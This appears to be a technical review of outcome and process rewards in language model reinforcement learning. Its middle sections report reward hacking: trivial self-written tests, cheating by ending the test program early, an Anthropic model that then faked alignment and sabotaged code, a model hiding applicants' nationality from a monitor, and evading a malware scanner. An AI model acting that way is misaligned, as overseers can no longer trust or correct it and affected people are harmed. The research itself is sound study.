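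The theorem also groups all flawed reasoning together, but training can reinforce a particular shortcut even while flawed reasoning as a whole declines. A shortcut that works 60% of the time beats the average of 42%, so its average advantage is +0.36 and training reinforces it. Once the model's average success rate rises above 60%, training starts to discourage it. Training never discourages a shortcut that works as often as sound reasoning, and recalling a memorised answer could be one.

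Wen and colleagues tested the claim on a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and reasoning that a judge model accepted. The trained model solved more problems than the original at any number of attempts up to 1,024. This is consistent with the results of Mang and colleagues, who compared outcome training with rubric training rather than with no training. Outcome rewards seem to improve mathematical reasoning but still leave a lot of bad reasoning in place.

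Reasoning can also be idle rather than wrong. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's written reasoning after each token and made it answer at once. They define the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) as

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, $p_k$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first $k$ of them, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are. A value near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

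In one study, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards only for its answers. The causal importance of its reasoning, or how much the reasoning affected the answer, fell on 19 of the puzzles and ended below 0.1 on 18. In a second test, another model tried to infer the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question. On 17 tasks, the answer became harder to infer from the reasoning alone. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the reasoning added little accuracy and the reward gave no incentive to keep it meaningful. The result comes mainly from small models on puzzles simple enough to solve without reasoning, and may not apply to problems that need many steps.

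One finding by Yu and colleagues does favour attending to the process from the start. On eight tasks where the reasoning had become empty, they supervised the process by example, fine-tuning the model on written explanations before reinforcement learning, and left the outcome reward unchanged. With 64 or more explanations, the reasoning became far more informative, and accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

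### Passing the check without doing the task

A model that passes the check without doing the task gives the user nothing, which is worse than giving them a true conclusion supported by a bad argument.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, describes a small case of this. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, and another model scored each test for validity and correctness. The first model then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For example, if a function should decide whether a number is prime, ten tests that use only prime numbers can all be correct, but a program that always returns "true" passes every one. The measured reward rose while performance on a separate set of good tests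 stayed poor. The team created this weakness on purpose, and told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also misbehave in others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where Anthropic knew such cheats were possible. The model learned to cheat, for example by making the test program quit early with the code that signals success. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code when working as an agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chats but not in agentic tasks.

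This is a reason not to wait for failures to appear, because repairing the check later wouldn't necessarily undo what the model had already learned. We can't tell from this how often it happens, because Anthropic had planted the knowledge of the cheats and chosen environments where they worked. Anthropic found three effective remedies, none of them a step reward: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. A model told this still cheated, but the behaviour no longer spread.

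### Harm on the way to a good result

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the safety case for supervising steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for the research organisation Ought. They contrast systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly with systems that developers optimise end to end on final results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes succeed or fail. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems on the same basis, especially for work such as thirty-year forecasts, where the outcome arrives too late to train on.

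An outcome reward can miss harmful side effects because nobody can write down a reward for "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them". Developers reward a proxy instead, and it doesn't fully separate what seems good from what is good. A more capable system can put more effort into exploiting that difference. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is the easiest way to raise the score, the system will eventually learn to do that in training. If each step is instead rewarded because somebody understands why it helps, exploiting the difference earns nothing. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which could raise its reward by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that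 caused it.

Ought's post offers no experiment and grants that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. It also describes the history of machine learning as one in which outcome-based training has won. Lightman and colleagues hoped their results removed the trade-off between safety and performance, since the safer method had also scored higher, but they had shown this only for choosing among solutions to math problems.

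*MONA* includes a test of hidden harm. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, but almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, given two applications with identical finances, it wrote reassuringly about a Welsh woman and doubtfully about an English one.

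The monitor's penalty was itself a process constraint, but it did not prevent the harm. It did not cause the concealment either, since the results barely changed when the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded references to nationality. The results depended instead on the rewriting step still receiving credit for the decision that followed.

### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues propose to remove that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step $i$ of an attempt with $T$ steps counts towards

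$$r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j$$

which is its own reward plus all later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$. Under MONA it counts only towards

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

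Suppose that in the test-writing task, trivial and thorough tests both score 1 for correctness, and the program passes all of the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 2.0 for trivial tests and 1.6 for thorough ones. MONA credits it with 1 either way, so the model has no incentive to make its own tests easy. In the experiment, which used the same scoring for both methods, the MONA model got less measured reward than the ordinary one but wrote better programs, judging by the separate tests. In the loan task, the MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

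The overseer's estimate has to come from judgement, not from results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based the estimate on the outcome, the model again covertly included nationality in its summaries. Automatic PRM step labels that come from completing a partial solution many times may help with credit assignment, but they also depend on outcomes, so they would not be expected to give the protection MONA is designed to provide.

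A model trained with MONA won't learn plans that its overseer can't follow, whether they are harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be excellent, and they think MONA would be unlikely to find it. MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected outputs. In a toy grid world, they varied how many future steps the agent took into account. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to cheat, but a short-sighted agent with an unreliable overseer failed at the task.

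For the systems of early 2025, the MONA paper recommends monitoring for reward hacking and correcting it when it appears, rather than using MONA. This is close to the outcome-first advice. The paper predicts that this approach will stop working once models can find strategies that people cannot recognise as bad.

### When a better check is enough

One can argue that many of these failures are faults in the check rather than in outcome rewards themselves. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. So it makes sense to ask whether the measure could be made more complete before adding step rewards.

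| Failure | Better outcome check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled or lucky answers | New questions, with several variants of each | Gaps in an argument that usually works |
| Trivial tests written by the model | Tests from another source | Faults that those tests don't cover |
| Quitting the test program early | Run the tests outside the model's reach and count how many finish | Other faults in the test program |
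| Hidden use of nationality | Change the nationality and compare decisions | Traits that nobody thought to vary |
| Damage that remains at the end, such as deleted files | Inspect the final state of the system | Anything irreversible that leaves no trace there |

The second and third rows are the clearest cases for a better check, because a step reward would leave the weakness in place and the model could still exploit it. The fourth is more surprising. Using nationality sounds like a fault in the process, but Farquhar and colleagues found it by comparing final decisions, after a monitor that read every word had missed it.

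How much harm flawed reasoning does depends on what the user needs. If they need only the number and a program can confirm it, a flawed derivation does little harm. A student, or anyone who has to rely on an answer they can't check, also needs a sound derivation, so a reward that ignores it measures the wrong outcome. Even then, step scores aren't necessarily the best remedy. Mang and colleagues compared three ways to detect flawed solutions with correct answers, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. An existing PRM, which scores each step, got about 0.38, a language model given a list of common flaws got about 0.55, and the rubric model, which gives one score to the finished solution, got 0.69.

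The reply is weakest for harm that doesn't show up in the final result. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for making a profit and discovers it can send ransomware by email. Measuring profit more accurately would not reveal this. A developer who foresees the danger can withhold access to email. If the developer instead trains against a scanner for malicious code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. If nobody has foreseen a harm, there is no check to improve or rule to add, and by the time the failure appears, the harm has already happened. Approval of each step could still help, because the overseer can withhold approval from steps whose purpose they can't see, even if they haven't identified the danger.

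## When is an outcome reward too sparse to learn from?

A model can learn nothing from an outcome reward even when the reward measures exactly the right thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes one in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The model could not do the task, so every attempt in every group scored zero. The fix was an easier task, a curriculum that raised the difficulty gradually, and a check before training that attempts at the same task don't all get the same score.

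Sparse outcome rewards are a common reason for adding step rewards, but a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts requires a different remedy from one that succeeds once in a thousand.

### The chance of a useful group

Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and each of $n$ attempts at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance that all of them succeed is $p^n$, and the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. In every other case, the group contains at least one success and one failure, which happens with probability

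$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Under GRPO, the model learns about the task only from these mixed groups, because every advantage in the other groups is zero. Other parts of the objective, such as a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, may still change the model, but they contain no information about how to succeed.

| Success rate $p$ | Mixed groups at $n = 8$ | Mixed groups at $n = 32$ | Attempts needed for an 80% chance |
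|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% | 32 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% | 161 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3% | 1,609 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

At a success rate of 5%, going from 8 to 32 attempts turns a task that usually provides no learning signal into one that usually does. At 0.1%, the same change makes little difference, and few developers have the compute for 1,600 attempts at one task in every round of training. The formula is also symmetric, so a task that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one that it solves 1% of the time.

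A developer can estimate $p$ by running the model on each task before training, but a short trial can mislead. If the success rate is 5%, there is a 19% chance that 32 attempts all fail. The developer needs 59 straight failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Tasks this hard are common for small models. *POPE* (2026), a paper on hard mathematics problems, reports that a 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half the problems in a widely used training set when given 32 attempts at each.

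Long tasks push $p$ down quickly. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error, it completes a 60-step task 4.6% of the time and a 135-step task 0.1% of the time. The real decline can be steeper. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained grade-school maths problems together so that each answer became an input to the next problem. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would solve 69% of two-problem chains and 39% of five-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 3.6%. They attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

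### Making more attempts

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that people have mistaken a shortage of attempts for a limit of outcome rewards. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps and about 100 users. The agent carries out a request by writing and running Python code over dozens of turns, and hidden tests check the final state of the apps. AppWorld has 90 training tasks. Its two main test sets are Test-Normal, with 168 tasks, and Test-Challenge, with 417, some of which use apps absent from training.

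Pu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if every hidden test passed and 0 otherwise, with no worked examples or step rewards. They made 32 attempts at each of the 90 tasks in each of 90 rounds, a total of 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours. They kept the hardest tasks, which an earlier team had dropped as harmful to training. Within about ten rounds, there were no longer any tasks where all 32 attempts failed. The hardest tasks still produced a mix of passes and failures long after the model had mastered the easy ones.

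In February 2026, the trained model topped AppWorld's public leaderboard, completing 86.9% of Test-Normal tasks and 67.6% of Test-Challenge tasks. Averaged over four runs with the same limits on turns and text, it scored 83.2% and 66.1%, compared with 32.4% and 19.7% for the original model. Two systems that Pu and colleagues list score higher on Test-Normal, but both add stored skills and other components to much larger closed models.

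To see which parts of the method mattered, they retrained the model six times with one setting changed. These scores are for Test-Normal with the tighter limits used in training:

| Change | Tasks completed (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | |
| Two updates from each batch of attempts, not one | 62.1 | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task, not 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5 | −7.0 |
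| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first, not over all tokens | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | 77.7 | −1.8 |

Each row is a single training run, so we don't know how much a repeat would differ. The two largest effects are also hard to interpret because splitting a batch into two updates changes three things at once. The second update uses attempts from a slightly outdated version of the model, the number of updates doubles, and each update is based on half as many attempts. Pu and colleagues don't claim that the outdated attempts caused the loss.

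The run with groups of eight made only a quarter as many attempts in total. At a success rate of 5%, four groups of eight have the same 81% chance of producing at least one mixed group as a single group of 32. The formula therefore supports making more attempts, but not necessarily using larger groups. Pu and colleagues did not compare the group sizes with equal numbers of attempts, which they call the most important check they did not run.

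In the last row, partial credit did slightly worse than pass or fail, though Pu and colleagues regard the difference as only suggestive. They conclude that partial credit compensates for too little sampling and is unnecessary when there is enough. However, they tested it only with 32 attempts per task, where pass or fail already worked. Partial credit would have the best chance of helping with groups of eight attempts, where most groups on a hard task contain no success. The comparison also doesn't test step rewards, because both scores come at the end of the attempt.

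A broken environment can look like a sparse reward. Similar AppWorld runs initially stalled at around 47% because server errors silently corrupted some attempts. After the team made the servers reliable, comparable runs reached 73 to 74%, a larger gain than any in the table.

Pu and colleagues also trained a model with 9 billion parameters to repair software, using 5,639 tasks from projects that don't appear in the test set. Training raised the share of issues it fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 31.3% to 47.9%. With more turns and text at test time, it fixed 50.2%. This makes it less likely that the method works only on a pool of 90 tasks, which the model was solving almost every time by the end of training. Both domains involve running code and have automatic checks, and Pu and colleagues limit their claim to such tasks.

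The reward for software repair distinguished between two kinds of failure. An attempt that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch scored −0.2, and a patch that failed the tests scored 0. Suppose that all 16 attempts in a group fail and four of them produce no patch. GRPO's formula then gives each failed patch an advantage of +0.58 and each attempt without a patch −1.73, so the model learns to submit a patch. With a pass-or-fail reward, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

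### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from in theory?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two versions of a dataset of $N$ recorded attempts, each $H$ steps long. One version records a reward for every step, while the other records only the total reward for each attempt. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, learning from totals is not much harder than learning from step rewards.

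The method is to find step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, and then hand them to any algorithm that expects step rewards. The extra error is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and $C$ measures coverage. For the same error, attempts that are twice as long require eight times as many recordings. That is a polynomial cost, much milder than one that doubles with every added step.

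Coverage means that the recordings contain the situations a better agent would reach and the actions it would take. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new agent would take an action in a given situation and how often the recorded agent took that action there. If a good repair agent starts by running the failing test in half its attempts, and the recorded agent did so in 1% of them, $C$ is at least 50. If the recorded agent never did, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem therefore assumes that someone has already found the useful actions, and a model with a success rate near zero hasn't found them.

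Coverage is especially hard to achieve for language models. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so a set of recordings can cover most positions without covering most games. A language model's state is normally all the text so far, including its own output, so two attempts never reach the same state again once they diverge. Covering the last step therefore requires covering the whole attempt, and $C$ can grow exponentially with the attempt's length.

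The step rewards in the theorem also add up to the final total. If a task gives a reward of 1 only for passing the tests, the two versions of the data are identical. A person who can tell that the agent has opened the right file adds information that this comparison leaves out. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that outcome data is inherently inferior, but it doesn't show that judgements about progress are worthless.

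When the model has to gather its own data, it also has to explore. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace $C$ with the smallest value that any choice of data could achieve. If that value is moderate, and the true rewards lie within the range the algorithm considers, the algorithm can learn from outcomes alone in a polynomial number of attempts. It deliberately tries whatever might still turn out well, given the results so far. GRPO has no such mechanism and samples its attempts from the current model.

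Chen and colleagues also construct tasks with only two steps, where the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as $d^2$ if the learner sees the reward for each step, but exponentially in $d$ if it sees only the total.

A theorem in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) is closer to how language models train. It considers a task with $H$ steps and a learner that starts by choosing at random. With a reward only at the end, the expected number of attempts needed to learn the task grows at least as fast as $2^H/H$. If a failed attempt also earns a reward for the steps before its first mistake, the number needed grows only polynomially with $H$. The difference is large in principle, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. But a pretrained model doesn't choose at random, and one that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of its attempts. The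 theorem also assumes a reliable way to locate the first mistake.

### The process reward inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO with an outcome reward contains an implicit step reward. In their proof, they arrange the attempts in a group as a tree, where attempts share a branch for as long as their text is identical, and treat each shared stretch of text as a step. The implicit reward for a step is the average outcome of all attempts that pass through it.

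The proof is mostly addition. The model gives a shared token the same probability in every attempt that contains it, so those attempts' contributions to GRPO's update for that token add together. The sum is the same whether each attempt contributes its own advantage or all of them contribute their average. Sullivan and Koller assume one update per batch and a loss averaged over all the tokens in the group.

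During training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts had no shared openings. A shared opening may be just a few words, however, and the overlaps became substantial only later in training, as the model's answers grew more alike.

The implicit reward helps with credit assignment but not with sparsity, because if every attempt fails, every branch of the tree has an average reward of zero.

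It can also discourage a useful opening. Suppose two of eight attempts fix a bug, and five of the eight start with the same command, including one that succeeds. Attempts with this opening succeed 20% of the time, against 25% for the whole group, and their advantages add up to about −0.58. Training therefore makes the opening less likely, even though it led to a correct fix. Sullivan and Koller divide the total advantage for a shared stretch by the number of attempts that share it, which reduces the −0.58 to −0.12. Their version beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, using two models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

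### Mixing in easier tasks

When sampling isn't enough, a developer can change the tasks or the starting point and leave the reward alone:

| Remedy | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Computing power and some successes | The cost rises steeply as the success rate falls |
| Easier tasks | Tasks that need the same skills | The model learns only the easy tasks |
| Partly solved starting points | A correct solution to each hard task | The model relies on the head start |
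| Supervised warm start | Worked examples | The model imitates examples without learning to solve new tasks |

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) compared using easier tasks with several more elaborate methods. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved it in training.

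Ordinary outcome training failed, as expected. So did a method that encourages varied attempts and two that assign credit to individual steps. Both step methods score a partial solution by the share of its completions that succeed. If none succeed, every step gets the same value, and the dense reward provides no more information than the sparse one. Step scores that don't depend on a complete success, such as the share of failing tests that now pass, avoid this particular weakness.

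Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models complete the partial solutions, and about half of the step scores became informative. The model being trained still didn't learn, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger models' solutions were too different from its own.

Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes worked, with no change to the algorithm or the reward. Two other mixtures with easier graphs didn't help on the hard graphs. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all four kinds did help, so the developer didn't need to know in advance which kind would work. The evidence covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model, and each group had only five attempts.

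Motwani and colleagues found that the order of training problems can matter too. They trained their model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training only on chains of five lowered it to 1.5%. Mixing all lengths at random lowered it to zero and reduced accuracy on chains of two from 35% to 13%. The staged training also improved performance on harder problems, raising the score on the AIME competition from 5.1% to 10.5%.

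Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of their task, staged training reduces the number of attempts needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the chain. Step rewards would bring the same improvement. The proof assumes that the model keeps what it learned in earlier stages and that each new stage adds one skill.

*POPE* also found that training on easy and hard mathematics problems together mostly sped up progress on the easy ones, and often stalled or reversed it on the hard ones. Easier tasks can clearly help a model start learning, but the successful ways of using them differ enough that a developer should track the success rate on the hard tasks separately. The average reward can rise while that rate stays at zero.

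### Starting from partly solved tasks

Starting the model near the end of the task raises the success rate more directly. A repair agent could begin with the fault already located, so it only has to write the fix. Once it does that reliably, it can start earlier.

*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to worked solutions. The model received most of a correct solution, completed the rest, and earned a reward for the final answer. On eight reasoning tasks, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter model. The gain came from mixing all the starting points together. Moving the starting point back in strict stages was only slightly better than the ordinary method, because performance dropped sharply at each change of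 stage. Xi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, and on mathematics they gave a small reward for any numeric answer, so the outcome reward wasn't the only training signal.

Later methods adjust the amount of help for each problem. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, 2025) bases it on the model's past rewards, and reports a synthetic task that the model learned this way but not through imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives no help on the first pass through the data. After each pass, it reveals another piece of a problem's solution if every attempt failed, and removes a piece if at least one succeeded. Help therefore fades as the model improves, and problems it can already solve never receive any.

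Most of these methods need correct solutions, which a developer could also use for a supervised warm start. Fine-tuning on worked examples raises the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both did this for their main reasoning models. A warm start isn't always necessary. Pu and colleagues trained their own model without one, although they cite earlier work in which scores on AppWorld collapsed without it.

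Two studies from 2026 suggest that solutions to hard problems are more useful as starting points than as examples to copy. *POPE* reports that solutions can guide a model's own attempts even when training on them directly doesn't help. *Reuse your FLOPs* compares the two approaches on hard mathematics with equal computing budgets and finds that starting from part of a solution beats a warm start followed by reinforcement learning.

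The solutions in that comparison can come from the model itself. The developer samples many attempts at a hard problem, keeps a correct one, and cuts it off at a random point between 40% and 80% of its length. The agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 135-step task once in a thousand attempts. If it starts with 60% of the steps done, it succeeds 6% of the time, and a group of 32 attempts will usually contain both successes and failures. The developer then has to run the 1,600 or so attempts needed to find the first solution only once, instead of in every round of training.

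## Can intermediate rewards be added without changing the goal?

Easier tasks and partly solved starting points leave the reward unchanged. Adding rewards for progress changes it, and the agent may learn to collect them without ever finishing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function gave the agent a bonus for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the bonus on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

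Toryn Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a track that has four positions and a goal at the far end. Each move along the track has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every forward move along the track. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so a round trip between two neighbouring positions gives a total of 1. Going straight from the first position to the goal gives 106. An agent that makes 107 round trips has already collected more than that, and it can keep going. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, a round trip totals −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

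### Paying for changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer first chooses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state $s$ the agent can be in. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task's own reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

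where $\gamma$ is the discount. On Klassen's track, Φ rises by 3 with each position. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy (a way of choosing actions) that is best with $F$ added is also best without it, and the other way round.

For attempts that end, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short derivation. Take an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and earns task rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$. Its shaped total is

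$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \left(r_i + \gamma\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. With three steps and no discount, for example, the added rewards sum to (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀. The agent cannot change the starting potential. If the final potential is zero, the shaping lowers the total of every attempt from the same start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The potentials cancel only if $F$ and the total use the same $\gamma$, a condition that *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists for language model agents.

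The original proof considers each action separately. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state $s$ by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Klassen notes that the reduction is the same under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer assumes something more about the task, any change to the reward other than a potential-based bonus or a positive rescaling may produce a worse policy. Such a change alters which policy is best in at least one task, but it may be harmless in a particular one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) separates two common cases. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't be collected repeatedly, but it can still change which of two attempts scores higher. A bonus given at every step is worse,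 since it can favour attempts just for being longer.

### The bug-repair agent again

Suppose a project has ten hidden tests, six of which pass when the agent starts. The outcome reward is 1 if all ten pass at the end and 0 otherwise, and rewards are not discounted. To encourage progress, a developer could add a reward of 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. Alternatively, the developer could define Φ as the fraction of tests passing, add the change in Φ to the reward after each edit, and set Φ to zero when the agent submits.

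| Attempt | Outcome reward | Total with 0.1 per newly passing test | Total with the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes all four failing tests | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Fixes one test and submits | 0 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Fixes one test, then breaks and refixes it 20 times | 0 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Submits the code untouched | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

With the first scheme, the attempt that breaks and refixes the same line gets the highest total reward of these attempts. With the potential, each break subtracts 0.1 and each repair adds 0.1, so the cycle adds nothing to the total. Submitting the code subtracts its current potential, so the last column is the outcome reward minus 0.6, the potential of the original code.

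Potential-based shaping preserves the order of policies even if the potential is inaccurate. Suppose Φ is the fraction of the project's own tests that pass, and the agent, which can edit those tests, deletes the four that fail. Φ rises to 1, but the agent loses that full amount when it submits. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property when it takes its potential from an AI model's judgement of images, which may be wrong.

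### Why partial credit is different

The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt stops, or shaping can make a worse ending earn more than a better one. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without a discount, an agent that keeps the shaping reward from those potentials receives 110 for the first ending and 1,000 for the second. Cancelling the shaping reward on the last move alone doesn't help, because the same gap could exist one step earlier and the agent would keep what it had already collected. The potential must also be zero when an attempt stops only because the agent has run out of turns, even if another attempt passes through the same state and continues.

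Ordinary partial credit violates this condition. If the developer rewards each change in the fraction of tests passing and doesn't subtract that reward later, the total is the outcome reward plus the final fraction, minus a constant, which is equivalent to giving partial credit at the end.

Keeping the final fraction of passing tests in the reward can change which plan is best. Suppose the agent can choose between a rewrite that fixes everything 30% of the time and otherwise breaks every test, and a cautious patch that always leaves nine of the ten tests passing. Under the outcome reward alone, the rewrite is worth 0.3 and the patch 0. With partial credit added, the rewrite is worth 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 and the patch 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the agent should now prefer the patch, even though it never fixes the bug. With Φ at zero on submission, the rewrite is worth −0.3 and the patch −0.6,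 so the rewrite is again the better plan. Some developers may well prefer the cautious patch, but rewarding it changes the goal, and they should choose the size of the partial credit with that in mind.

### What is left under GRPO

All the attempts in a GRPO group start from the same bug report and the same code, so they share the same $s_0$. If each attempt gets one total score without a discount, and the final potential is zero, the shaped score of attempt $i$ is

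$$r'_i = r_i - \Phi(s_0)$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant and leaves the advantages unchanged, just as it does with a format reward that every attempt earns. In a group of eight attempts with two successes, each success still gets an advantage of about +1.73. If all eight attempts fail, they all score −0.6 and the model still learns nothing.

Exact potential-based shaping can't solve the sparse-reward problem when GRPO uses only each response's total reward. An added reward that changes the advantages in this setting isn't exact potential-based shaping, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Partial credit lets the model learn from a group of failed responses because the final potential stays in each response's total.

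*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model agent, proves the corresponding result for expected total reward. The shaped objective equals the task objective minus a constant. Its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the final quality of the work.

*TACO* (2026) takes a looser approach with an agent that uses tools. It measures whether a trial answer is correct before and after a tool call, and uses the difference as an extra signal under GRPO. This difference has the form of $F$ with $\gamma = 1$, but the paper calls the theorem "a soundness argument" for the design and does not claim a guarantee. If the method added every difference to each attempt's total, including a final return to zero, the signal would disappear.

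### Credit for each step

The potential does have an effect if each step has its own credit. A standard choice is to credit a step with its own reward and all later ones, since it can't have caused the earlier ones. Without a discount, the sum from step $t$ onwards telescopes to

$$G_t = r - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $r$ is the final outcome reward. Suppose an agent makes three edits, and the fraction of tests passing before each is 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If it ends up fixing the bug, the edits receive +0.4, +0.1 and +0.6. If it fails, they receive −0.6, −0.9 and −0.4. The second edit broke five tests, and it gets the least credit for a success and the most blame for a failure. The first edit fixed three tests but still gets −0.6 when the attempt fails. As with outcome-only GRPO, its usefulness shows up only over many attempts.

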